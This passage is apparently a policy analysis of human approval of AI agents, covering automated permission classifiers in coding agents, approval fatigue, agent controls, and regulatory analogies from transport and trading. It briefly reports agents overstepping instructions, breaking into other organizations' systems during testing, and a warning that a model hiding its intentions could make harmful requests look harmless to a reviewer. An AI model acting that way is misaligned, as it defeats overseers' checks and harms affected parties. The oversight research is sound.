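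A high approval rate is compatible with careful review. If one command in 500 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them. Users reject plans more often than commands, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan lets them judge, for example, whether the agent has understood the task, while a single command may mean little without the steps around it.

| Arrangement | What the user decides | How Claude Code users behave |
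|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Whether each command or edit goes ahead | Approve 97% of prompts |
| Approval of a plan | Whether the proposed approach is right | Reject 39% of plans |
| Permission list | Which commands may always run | 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026 |
| Automated review | Usually nothing, unless the agent asks or the check keeps blocking it | Default on individual and team plans since August 2026 |
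| No permission checks | Nothing | Start 25% of interactive sessions this way |

Many of the permission lists were almost as permissive as having no checks. For example, a rule that always allows Python lets the agent do nearly anything a Python program can do. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic for its coding agent, Codex, had also allowed every command that begins with "python".

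In the independent data in *Habituation at the Gate*, even experienced reviewers approved agents' finished code less than half the time. Reviewing code and answering permission prompts are different tasks, so the gap between their approval rates does not measure a difference in care. It does suggest that people under a legal duty of "human approval" could behave very differently depending on what they have to approve.

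### Why companies are automating approval

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Large business customers initially had to turn it on themselves. In October, the company announced it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the current project freely. A separate AI classifier checks riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting a website, and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. The agent then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

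The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that they could not sway the classifier toward a bad decision. This design combines the two deployment patterns. A unified agent does the work, while a separate component with one narrow task decides whether each action may proceed. Engineers can test that component separately, as Drexler recommended.

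OpenAI released a similar option for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs permission to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would previously have needed a person's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in the other three.

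Sessions with Auto-review therefore stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, users still have to approve Codex's access to an application when Codex operates their computer directly.

Both companies say manual prompts make users less safe, because people who tire of them approve without reading, write broad permission rules or turn off all checks. Anthropic supports this with a study of 1,053 paid testers who used a coding agent in a test environment. Each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. 13.6% rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% for commands shown early in a session to about 5% for those shown after 50 or more prompts.

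Hossain and colleagues' volunteers rejected a much larger share of unsafe requests than Anthropic's testers did, but half the requests they saw were unsafe. Dangerous commands were much rarer in Anthropic's test, as they would be at work. However, Anthropic's testers had none of their own code or data at risk, so the result may understate how carefully developers protect their own systems. Anthropic also chose the test for a product change it wanted to make.

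The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also relies on an AI model's grading of the harm.

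The automated checks still miss some dangerous actions. In an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

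Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because that would slow users without necessarily making them safer. It prefers rules based on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The advice suits Anthropic commercially, since the company sells agents that run for hours, but it is also close to what Article 14 of the AI Act already requires. The usage data support the advice for routine commands, but provide little evidence for or against a rule limited to a few consequential actions, such as large payments.

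### Which controls companies document

Outside coding, the AI Agent Index gives the broadest view of the controls products offer. Staufer and colleagues recorded what companies had documented about 30 agents by the end of 2025.

| Documented control | Number of products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A detailed record of the agent's actions and visible reasoning | 10 |
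| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |
| Approval for high-risk steps in a browser, such as signing in or paying | 4 |
| Approval for sensitive operations by command-line agents, such as editing files | 3 |

Stop controls are much more common than built-in approvals, which suits a law that requires only the ability to intervene. But Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four products that can run on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. On some business platforms, the customer's only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A company that wanted to halt one faulty recruiting agent might have to shut down its invoicing agent too.

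Staufer and colleagues based these counts on documents and did not test the products. Only four companies commented substantively on their entries, so the Index may omit some existing controls. The approval counts also exclude platforms that let each customer decide which actions need approval.

Business surveys provide more information about adoption than about those decisions. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. In a 2025 survey of practitioners, cited by Anthropic, Pan and colleagues found that agents in regular use tended to be simple and supervised by people. That survey predates the move to automated review.

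Anthropic's customer accounts describe where some firms still leave decisions to people. A team at Adobe uses auto mode to build and check web pages, and its engineers review the finished changes. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual review when the agent comments on colleagues' code. In these cases, people review work when it is finished or about to affect someone else. Anthropic selected these customers to promote its product, so they may not be typical.

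### What an approval costs

Approvals take up reviewers' time. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took from about 16 seconds per decision with the shortest prompt to 39 seconds with the full log. At those speeds, 100 prompts would take between 27 and 65 minutes a day. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, that is $27 to $65 a day for each developer.

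An agent can wait far longer for permission than a user takes to grant it. If a developer starts an agent at 6 p.m. and leaves, and it asks for permission five minutes later, it does nothing until she returns at 9 a.m. A decision that takes 16 seconds has delayed the work by almost 15 hours. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the feature was built partly because users who get frequent prompts can't start a large task and walk away.

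Anthropic reports that developers who use auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes ready for review. This is the closest available figure for how much approvals reduce output. However, the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt auto mode, and the figure does not measure the quality of the pull requests.

More output also adds work at the next checkpoint. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the volume of code changes per developer at Meta rose 51% while reviewers' capacity stayed flat. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves low-risk changes automatically and sends riskier ones to people. A company that replaces step-by-step approval with a final review may therefore come under pressure to automate that review too.

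Checkpoints become even more burdensome as tasks get longer. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working hours, that it can complete half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A rule requiring approval after each hour's worth of human work would interrupt a 27-hour task 26 times and a one-hour task not at all. If the trend continued for another year, the longest horizon would be about ten times as long.

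The exact time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR's tasks are also self-contained, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares their length to the time a new hire or freelancer would need, so an employee who already knew the project might finish sooner.

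A model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, which gives most businesses a strong reason to check the finished work, and sometimes to check earlier. If an agent makes a mistake in the first hour that ruins a 27-hour task, a checkpoint then could prevent 26 hours of wasted work. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep some checkpoints, but they would place them where mistakes are expensive for the company, which may not be where mistakes are dangerous for other people.

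People also give agents less autonomy than these tests suggest is possible. When METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 99.9% of Claude Code turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first measures how long tasks take people and the second measures how long the agent runs. Still, Anthropic believes models could already work more independently than users let them. If so, autonomy could increase for some time even without better models, as users change their habits and companies change their defaults.

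### Delayed and altered releases in Europe

Europe offers a partial test of whether regulation changes what companies deploy. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examined 375 large language models and found that 11% arrived late or never in the EU, compared with 7% in the UK. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, accounted for most of the regulatory delays. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but cautioned that enforcing it could create barriers later.

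The UK comparison fits that conclusion. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it kept data protection rules based on the GDPR, and some models arrived late there too. The EU's higher share could have several causes, including how strictly national authorities apply the rules.

The delays had also largely ended by 2026. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model from either market in the first five months of the year. GovAI suggests that companies had got better at complying and that regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. It adds that US national security policy may now be the greater barrier, since US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos.

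These figures count models, so they can't show whether companies changed how much an agent may do alone. They also cover a period before the AI Act's oversight duties apply. The lack of an effect so far is therefore weak evidence about what Article 14 will do.

The clearest recent case of a withheld assistant involves competition law. In June 2026, Apple announced that its new Siri AI would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU and gave no release date. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Chan (2026) reports in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* that Apple said it would have to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections. The European Commission rejected Apple's proposal to introduce a solution over 18 months.

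The Commission replied that nothing in the Act prevented Apple from launching Siri AI, and that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption. An exemption would have denied other companies' agents an equal chance with iPhone users. Whichever account is right, the dispute was about which companies' agents get access to the phone, and neither side asked for more human approval. If the Commission succeeds, Europeans may have more agents that can act on their phones.

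Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a 2025 survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation, largely because of data handling and safety checks. Another 60% had made no such changes. The figures do not separate the AI Act from other laws, or agents from other products.

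Use of agents in Europe is growing but still behind other markets, according to an OpenAI report covered in *'The EU's next chapter in AI is agentic'* (Hale, 2026). Regulation could be one reason, but differences in language, wages and the size of the software industry could produce the same gap.

A legal requirement for human approval would probably affect releases less than these laws have. Apple would have to open parts of its operating system to competitors to satisfy the Digital Markets Act, whereas Anthropic could meet an approval requirement by restoring a setting that Claude Code already has. Business customers can already turn auto mode off for all their staff. A company would therefore have little reason to withhold an agent from Europe over such a requirement. But many users would probably switch away from manual approval if they could, as they did when it was the default everywhere.

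## How autonomy limits have fared in other industries

Anthropic could replace manual approval in Claude Code with an automated check because no law required a person to approve the agent's commands. In transport, regulators have often kept a person at the controls long after a machine could do most of the work. Financial regulators instead let trading algorithms run at full speed but required automatic limits on what they could do.

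### Driverless vehicles

California lets companies remove the driver in stages. Under the rules the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to run a commercial service. Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase and heavy trucks 500,000. Of the million test miles required for heavy trucks, 200,000 must be in California, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The manufacturer must also submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas for the DMV to evaluate.

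California's DMV can revoke a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk, and it has already used similar powers. In October 2023, a car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

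The staged permits cost truck companies little compared with a permanent requirement for a driver. The American Transportation Research Institute put drivers' wages and benefits at about 97 cents a mile in 2023, out of total operating costs of $2.27. At that rate, a company would pay drivers about $485,000 for the first 500,000 miles. If the law always required a driver, each truck would cost an extra $97,000 for every year in which it covered 100,000 miles.

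California's legislature tried to impose the more expensive rule with Assembly Bill 316 of 2023 (unrelated to the 2025 bill of the same number on AI defences). The bill would have required human safety drivers in heavy trucks for at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The Teamsters union sponsored it, and technology companies and business groups opposed it. The head of the state's labor federation estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs (Fortune, 2023).

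California's AB 316, which would have required a human in autonomous trucks, passed the Senate 36 to 2 and the Assembly 69 to 4 (Transport Topics, *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in the *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023) that existing law already gave the DMV enough authority. He vetoed a nearly identical bill a year later. The *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024) cited 35 jurisdictions, including Arizona and Nevada.

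California banned companies from testing autonomous heavy trucks on public roads until new rules lifted the ban in April 2026. The DMV gave the first permits to Aurora and Kodiak in August, but both companies must still keep a safety driver behind the wheel. The Teamsters had sued on 5 August to have the rules repealed. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, describes the union's case as mainly procedural. The union argues that the DMV failed to study the economic effects properly and gave too little weight to the risk to other road users. The dispute may reach the state's next governor, who will have to balance labor concerns against a priority of the technology industry (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*).

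By September, Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*, 2026). The company expected to start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year and considered its safety case 93% complete (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026). A company can meet most of California's mileage requirement in other states, some of which already allow trucks without drivers. California has so far kept its requirement for a human driver, but the DMV designed that requirement to end.

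The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on who is responsible for a self-driving vehicle. A company must obtain authorization for the vehicle and answer for how the vehicle drives. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding, but must take over if the vehicle gives a proper warning. Regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorization. Injured people usually claim from the vehicle's insurer under an earlier law, and the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

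The Act allows a vehicle to travel without a human driver if it is authorized to do so and a licensed operator oversees it. Its safety standard is that of a careful and competent human driver. In June 2025, the government brought forward permits for small driverless passenger services to spring 2026. It expected the full scheme to start in the second half of 2027, so the Act's transfer of responsibility has had little testing.

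### Airliner crews

Airliners once had up to five people in the cockpit, including a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. New equipment replaced these three one by one. In 1981, a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new jets, and airlines gradually stopped employing flight engineers. US and EU rules still require at least two pilots on airline jets.

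The second pilot is expensive. The bank UBS estimated in 2017 that airlines could save about $35 billion a year by flying without pilots, although removing only one would save much less. Aircraft manufacturers have been more interested in extended minimum-crew operations, a smaller change in which one pilot flies the cruise part of a long flight while the other rests. Airlines now carry a third or fourth pilot on long flights so that two can always be at the controls.

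The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of letting one pilot fly alone while the other rests, and published the results in 2025. The researchers could not sufficiently show that, with today's cockpits, this would be as safe as current practice. A pilot flying alone might fall asleep or become ill, and nobody would cross-check that pilot's actions. A resting pilot called back in an emergency might also need several minutes to become fully alert. EASA turned to better cockpit technology, which leaves open the possibility of smaller crews later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is also moving toward specific requirements for AI in aviation.

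Unions have organized to defend the rule. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) campaign *Safety Starts With 2* calls for at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes how cabin crew, ground staff, air traffic controllers and engineers have joined the pilots. The ITF presents smaller cockpit crews as the first step toward replacing other aviation workers, which gives those workers a reason to take part.

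For 40 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let qualified pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, although the aircraft's certification normally required two pilots. The FAA recently ended this exemption, which affected roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). It cited safety concerns and widespread noncompliance in training and operations (Aviation Week, *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citations*).

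The change may not last. In October 2026, FAA head Bryan Bedford was open to a new way for one pilot to fly these Citation jets, with extra training and changes to the aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*). But the two-pilot rule for airliners has held for more than four decades.

### Train crews

American freight trains had about five crew members in the 1960s. By the 1990s they had two, an engineer who drives and a conductor who manages the train and deals with problems. No federal rule set a minimum crew size. In July 2013, a train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and its cargo of crude oil exploded, killing 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began to study crew sizes the next month.

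The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, because accident data did not show that smaller crews were less safe. It also tried to override state laws on crew size. A federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021 because the FRA had not properly explained its change of position or followed its usual procedure, according to FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*.

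The FRA issued its current rule in April 2024. About 13,500 people and organizations had commented on the proposal, and more than 98.5% of the comments supported it. According to the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the rule requires two crew members by default, but smaller railroads can generally notify the FRA and use one person on trains without hazardous materials. They must also fit an alerter on these trains, which sounds an alarm and eventually stops the train if the engineer becomes inactive. Small railroads that had already run one-person trains for at least two years may continue, even with hazardous cargo.

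The largest railroads need approval from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) before switching to one-person crews. They must submit a detailed risk assessment and show that the change is "as safe or safer than" using two people. The FRA takes public comments for 60 days and normally decides within 120 days of receiving the request. Railroads that get approval must report safety data every year.

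The cost of the rule depends partly on how often the FRA grants approval. The agency estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. The railroads told the court that their labor costs would surge (Chiem, 2024, *Railroads Ask 11th Circ. To Void New Train Crew Size Rule*) because they would lose the savings from moving to one-person crews. They also considered the approval standard almost impossible to meet. The court found no evidence that the standard was so hard to meet, and it rejected the railroads' cost estimates, some of which concerned the stricter 2016 proposal.

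On 11 August 2026, the court upheld the rule 2–1. The majority held that the FRA could rely on research, first-hand accounts and recent trends, such as longer trains and more accidents caused by human error, without waiting for enough crashes to provide statistical proof. It also noted that an automatic collision-prevention system did not perform eight of the conductor's safety functions. The dissenting judge objected that the FRA had not linked those accidents to crew size. The National Taxpayers Union, which supported the railroads, argues that one-person crews have operated safely and that no substantial data show a need for two.

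The rule had also survived a change of government. In September 2025, the FRA's deputy administrator said the agency had to remove ten regulations for every new one (Progressive Railroading, *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says*, 2025). The Trump administration nevertheless defended the crew rule in court, and the locomotive engineers' union BLET gave it "full credit" for doing so. Even with the rule in force, the FRA could approve enough one-person crews that most trains would no longer have two people.

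### Algorithmic trading

A person cannot approve every order a trading algorithm sends. On 1 August 2012, a faulty system at the American broker Knight Capital made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to an error, but nobody acted on them.

The market access rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, requires brokers that connect to an exchange to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The rule also ended "naked" access, in which a customer used a broker's connection without passing through the broker's checks. The consultancy Aite Group estimated in 2009 that such access accounted for 38% of US stock trading. Traders valued it because checks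 slowed their orders slightly. After the rule took effect, they could still trade within a tiny fraction of a second.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. Knight had some controls, but none that compared all its outgoing orders with a firm-wide limit. The fine was small next to the trading loss, which already gave other brokers a strong reason to improve their controls.

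EU rules that have applied since 2018 require algorithmic trading firms to have a "kill function" that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders. Firms must also limit the price, value and number of orders, and monitor trading in real time. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a preset number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. This check requires human intervention only after unusually repetitive activity.

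A mistake at Citigroup in London in May 2022 shows the difference between controls that block an order automatically and warnings that a person can dismiss. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up warning about the rest without having to read all the alerts in it, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order. British regulators, who had kept the EU rules, fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

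These rules have faced less resistance than a requirement for human approval would have, because firms can comply and still trade at machine speed. In 2015, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission made a more intrusive proposal, which would have registered more algorithmic traders and given its staff easier access to their source code. Firms objected strongly to exposing their code, and the commission withdrew the proposal in 2020 in favour of general principles for exchanges.

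### What seems to make a limit last

| Limit | Can an inspector check it easily? | Who has to comply | Can the regulator withdraw permission? | Organized defenders | Does it end once safety is shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety drivers in California's autonomous trucks | Yes | Two companies with permits in August 2026 | Yes | Teamsters | Yes, in stages |
| Two pilots on airliners | Yes | Licensed airlines | Yes | Pilots' and other transport unions | No fixed process |
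| Two-person train crews | Yes | A few large railroads and many small ones | It can refuse large railroads a one-person crew | Rail unions | For individual railroads, with approval |
| Automatic limits on trading | Partly, through tests and records | Brokers and trading firms | Yes | No comparable group | No |

Crew-size rules are hard for an airline or railroad to break unnoticed because an inspector can count the people in a cockpit or locomotive. The Citation exemption was harder to enforce because its safety depended on how pilots trained and flew. When many operators failed to comply, the FAA returned to a rule based on the number of pilots. Counting people does not show whether they are paying attention, although a train's alerter can at least detect an engineer who has stopped responding.

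Limits are also easier to enforce when only a few companies must comply and all of them need permission to operate. California's DMV could take Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads with one decision. The FAA's exemption covered about 1,250 jets, probably spread among many owners, so checking each pilot's training would have taken inspectors much more work.

An organized group can protect a rule when the government changes. Rail unions supported the crew rule under both Biden and Trump, and took part in the court case. But Newsom vetoed the human-driver law the Teamsters wanted, even though the legislature had passed it overwhelmingly. The Teamsters were also asking California to keep people in trucks that companies already planned to run without them, while the rail unions were defending what most railroads already did.

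Timing may matter as much as the other conditions. Regulators fixed the minimum at two pilots and two train crew members after technology had already removed other jobs, so most companies could comply without hiring anyone. A rule costs more once companies have reorganized their work around a smaller crew, because they have to add people back.

A limit that ends when a company proves its system safe is easier to defend in court and against critics. The Eleventh Circuit relied partly on the approval process when it rejected the railroads' arguments about labor costs, as a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation notes. The short-line railroads' association, which lost the case, also mentions this process in its account (ASLRRA, 2026). But companies can eventually use the same process to remove the person, which undermines the limit if its aim is to keep people involved permanently.

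### How much four cases can prove

Four hand-picked cases can't show which of these conditions makes a limit last. Several conditions occur together in the transport cases, so their effects can't be separated. Two of the limits are also recent. The train rule took effect in June 2024, and California's truck rules are less than eight months old.

People also tend to remember limits that survived. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person to walk ahead of a self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. Anyone could see whether that person was there, and few people owned such vehicles, yet Parliament exempted lighter vehicles from these restrictions in 1896. For decades, Oregon banned drivers from pumping their own petrol. Inspectors could easily check that too, but the state largely ended the ban in 2023. These examples suggest that an easily inspected rule can still fail when enough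 people find it inconvenient and no longer believe it makes them safer.

Transport also differs from office work in ways that favour strict rules. A derailment or plane crash can kill many people at once, and investigators can usually find out who was at the controls. An agent that sends a wrong invoice causes less alarm. Comparisons within an industry are more informative because fewer other factors vary. The Citation exemption and the two-pilot rule, for example, had the same regulator, but only the rule was simple to check. This comparison is still weak evidence, because private owners and airlines differ in many other ways.

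### Which conditions software agents meet

Suppose a law required an accountant to approve every payment above $10,000 that a company's agent makes. As with the cold-room technician, an inspector could confirm that the software waits for approval but not that the accountant reads the request. The approval might come from a script that uses the accountant's password. A railroad can't use a script to satisfy a rule requiring two people in a locomotive, because the second person has to be physically there.

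The number of operators is an even bigger problem, because any company can run an agent. The SEC avoids a similar problem by enforcing the market access rule through brokers, so it does not have to inspect every customer's algorithm. Banks and the companies that host AI models could enforce limits on many agents in the same way, but not on an agent that runs on a downloaded model inside its owner's network.

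Most companies do not need a licence to run an agent, and proposals to require one have not become law. Agents used by doctors, lawyers and accountants are more like the transport cases. A professional who lets an agent work unsupervised could lose the right to practise, and professional associations have a reason to defend rules that keep their members involved. Software developers, who are among the heaviest users of agents, have no comparable licence and few strong unions, and many choose to let their agents act without approval.

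Proving an agent safe would be difficult because developers change it so often. California requires autonomous vehicle manufacturers to apply for a permit modification when they make any of seven kinds of change, such as altering the level of automation, and this triggers further mileage and safety requirements. Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would have a similar effect. A company could compare an agent's rate of common mistakes with and without human approval, as railroads have to compare one-person crews with two-person crews, but it could not do this for disasters too rare to appear in its records.

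Delay also makes a general approval requirement harder to impose. If lawmakers had required manual approval while it was still Claude Code's default, Anthropic could have complied without changing the product. Most new users now start with automated approval, and the EU's oversight duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment will not apply until December 2027. By then, many companies may have organized their work around agents that rarely stop for approval.

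Of the four cases, trading algorithms are the most similar to agents because they act quickly, many firms use them, and their users want to keep that speed. Limits modelled on the trading rules would therefore be easier to sustain than approval of every action. For example, a bank could refuse an agent's payments above a daily total, and the agent's software could shut it down after 50 payments until an employee restarts it. The employee would only have to check the agent's work occasionally, but a unified agent could do everything between shutdowns.

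## Court cases, incidents and enforcement

The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight Capital under a rule written for stock trading. No such rule covered the first disputes about AI agents, so judges have applied older laws on negligence, discrimination and hacking. None of the three best-known cases has led to an order requiring a person to approve an AI system's actions. In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing broke into other organizations' systems, and the companies responded mostly with tighter security and automated monitoring.

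### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking flights to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt brought a small claim in British Columbia.

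In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

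Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the linked page. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A company therefore can't easily make customers responsible for checking its chatbot's answers by linking to the correct one. A disclaimer in the contract might work better. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but that argument failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

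Damages this small give a company little reason to have staff check a chatbot's answers. Suppose a check costs $2 and catches 60% of errors. If each error costs the company $650.88, checking pays for itself only if the chatbot misleads more than about one customer in 195. If only one misled customer in ten makes a claim, that threshold rises to about one in 20.

Before the claim, Air Canada told Moffatt it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Ars Technica found no chatbot on the airline's website two days after the decision, but that does not show why it was missing or for how long. The chatbot only answered questions. If it had been an agent that could issue refunds, the airline might have lost money by paying Moffatt in error, and would have had its own reason to require approval for refunds.

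### Workday's screening software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, often within minutes, according to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026). In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

US discrimination laws cover employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, in the legal sense of people or companies that act for them. In July 2024, a federal court in California rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an agent because, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, its customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and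 advancing others.

In May 2025, the court let the age-discrimination claim against Workday proceed on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over "disparate impact", meaning a practice that harms one group more than others, intentionally or not. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view. The California court still refused to dismiss the claims, according to HR Dive. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

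The agent theory depends on which task the employer delegated, not on how long the software runs or how many parts it has. A component that only ranks applicants could expose its vendor to liability if employers let the ranking determine who gets rejected. The SCHUFA ruling in Europe similarly treated a credit score as a decision when banks relied on it heavily. Workday has a stronger argument that employers never delegated the task if recruiters read the applications and decide for themselves, so its case gives vendors some reason to want this kind of human review.

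Having people read the applications that Workday's software rejects would be expensive. Workday told the court that the software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period the case covers. At one minute each, reading them would take more than 18 million hours. Workday would spend far less by testing its software for bias or having employers accept more of the risk by contract, and no court order so far would stop it from choosing those measures instead.

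### Perplexity's assistant on Amazon

Comet, Perplexity's browser, has an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant runs on the user's computer, sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. Amazon tried to block the assistant and demanded that Perplexity stop. When that failed, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. In March 2026, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily barred Perplexity from letting the assistant into Amazon's store.

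The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction on 4 August. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court reasoned that Perplexity does not "access" Amazon's computers because its servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. In the court's view, the user accesses the site, not the assistant, because the law refers to access by a person and the assistant is a tool. The court was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for shopping with an agent.

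Because this reasoning does not depend on how closely the user supervises the assistant, the ruling gives Perplexity no reason to add the approval steps that Comet lacked in 2025. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the ruling to give developers a strong incentive to build agents that work through users' browsers and devices instead of connecting to websites from the developer's computers. An agent on the user's own screen may be easier to watch, but the user can also leave it running unattended.

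Users may now carry more of the risk. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the court left tort claims open. In a comment on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could instead sue the assistant's users. The court said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

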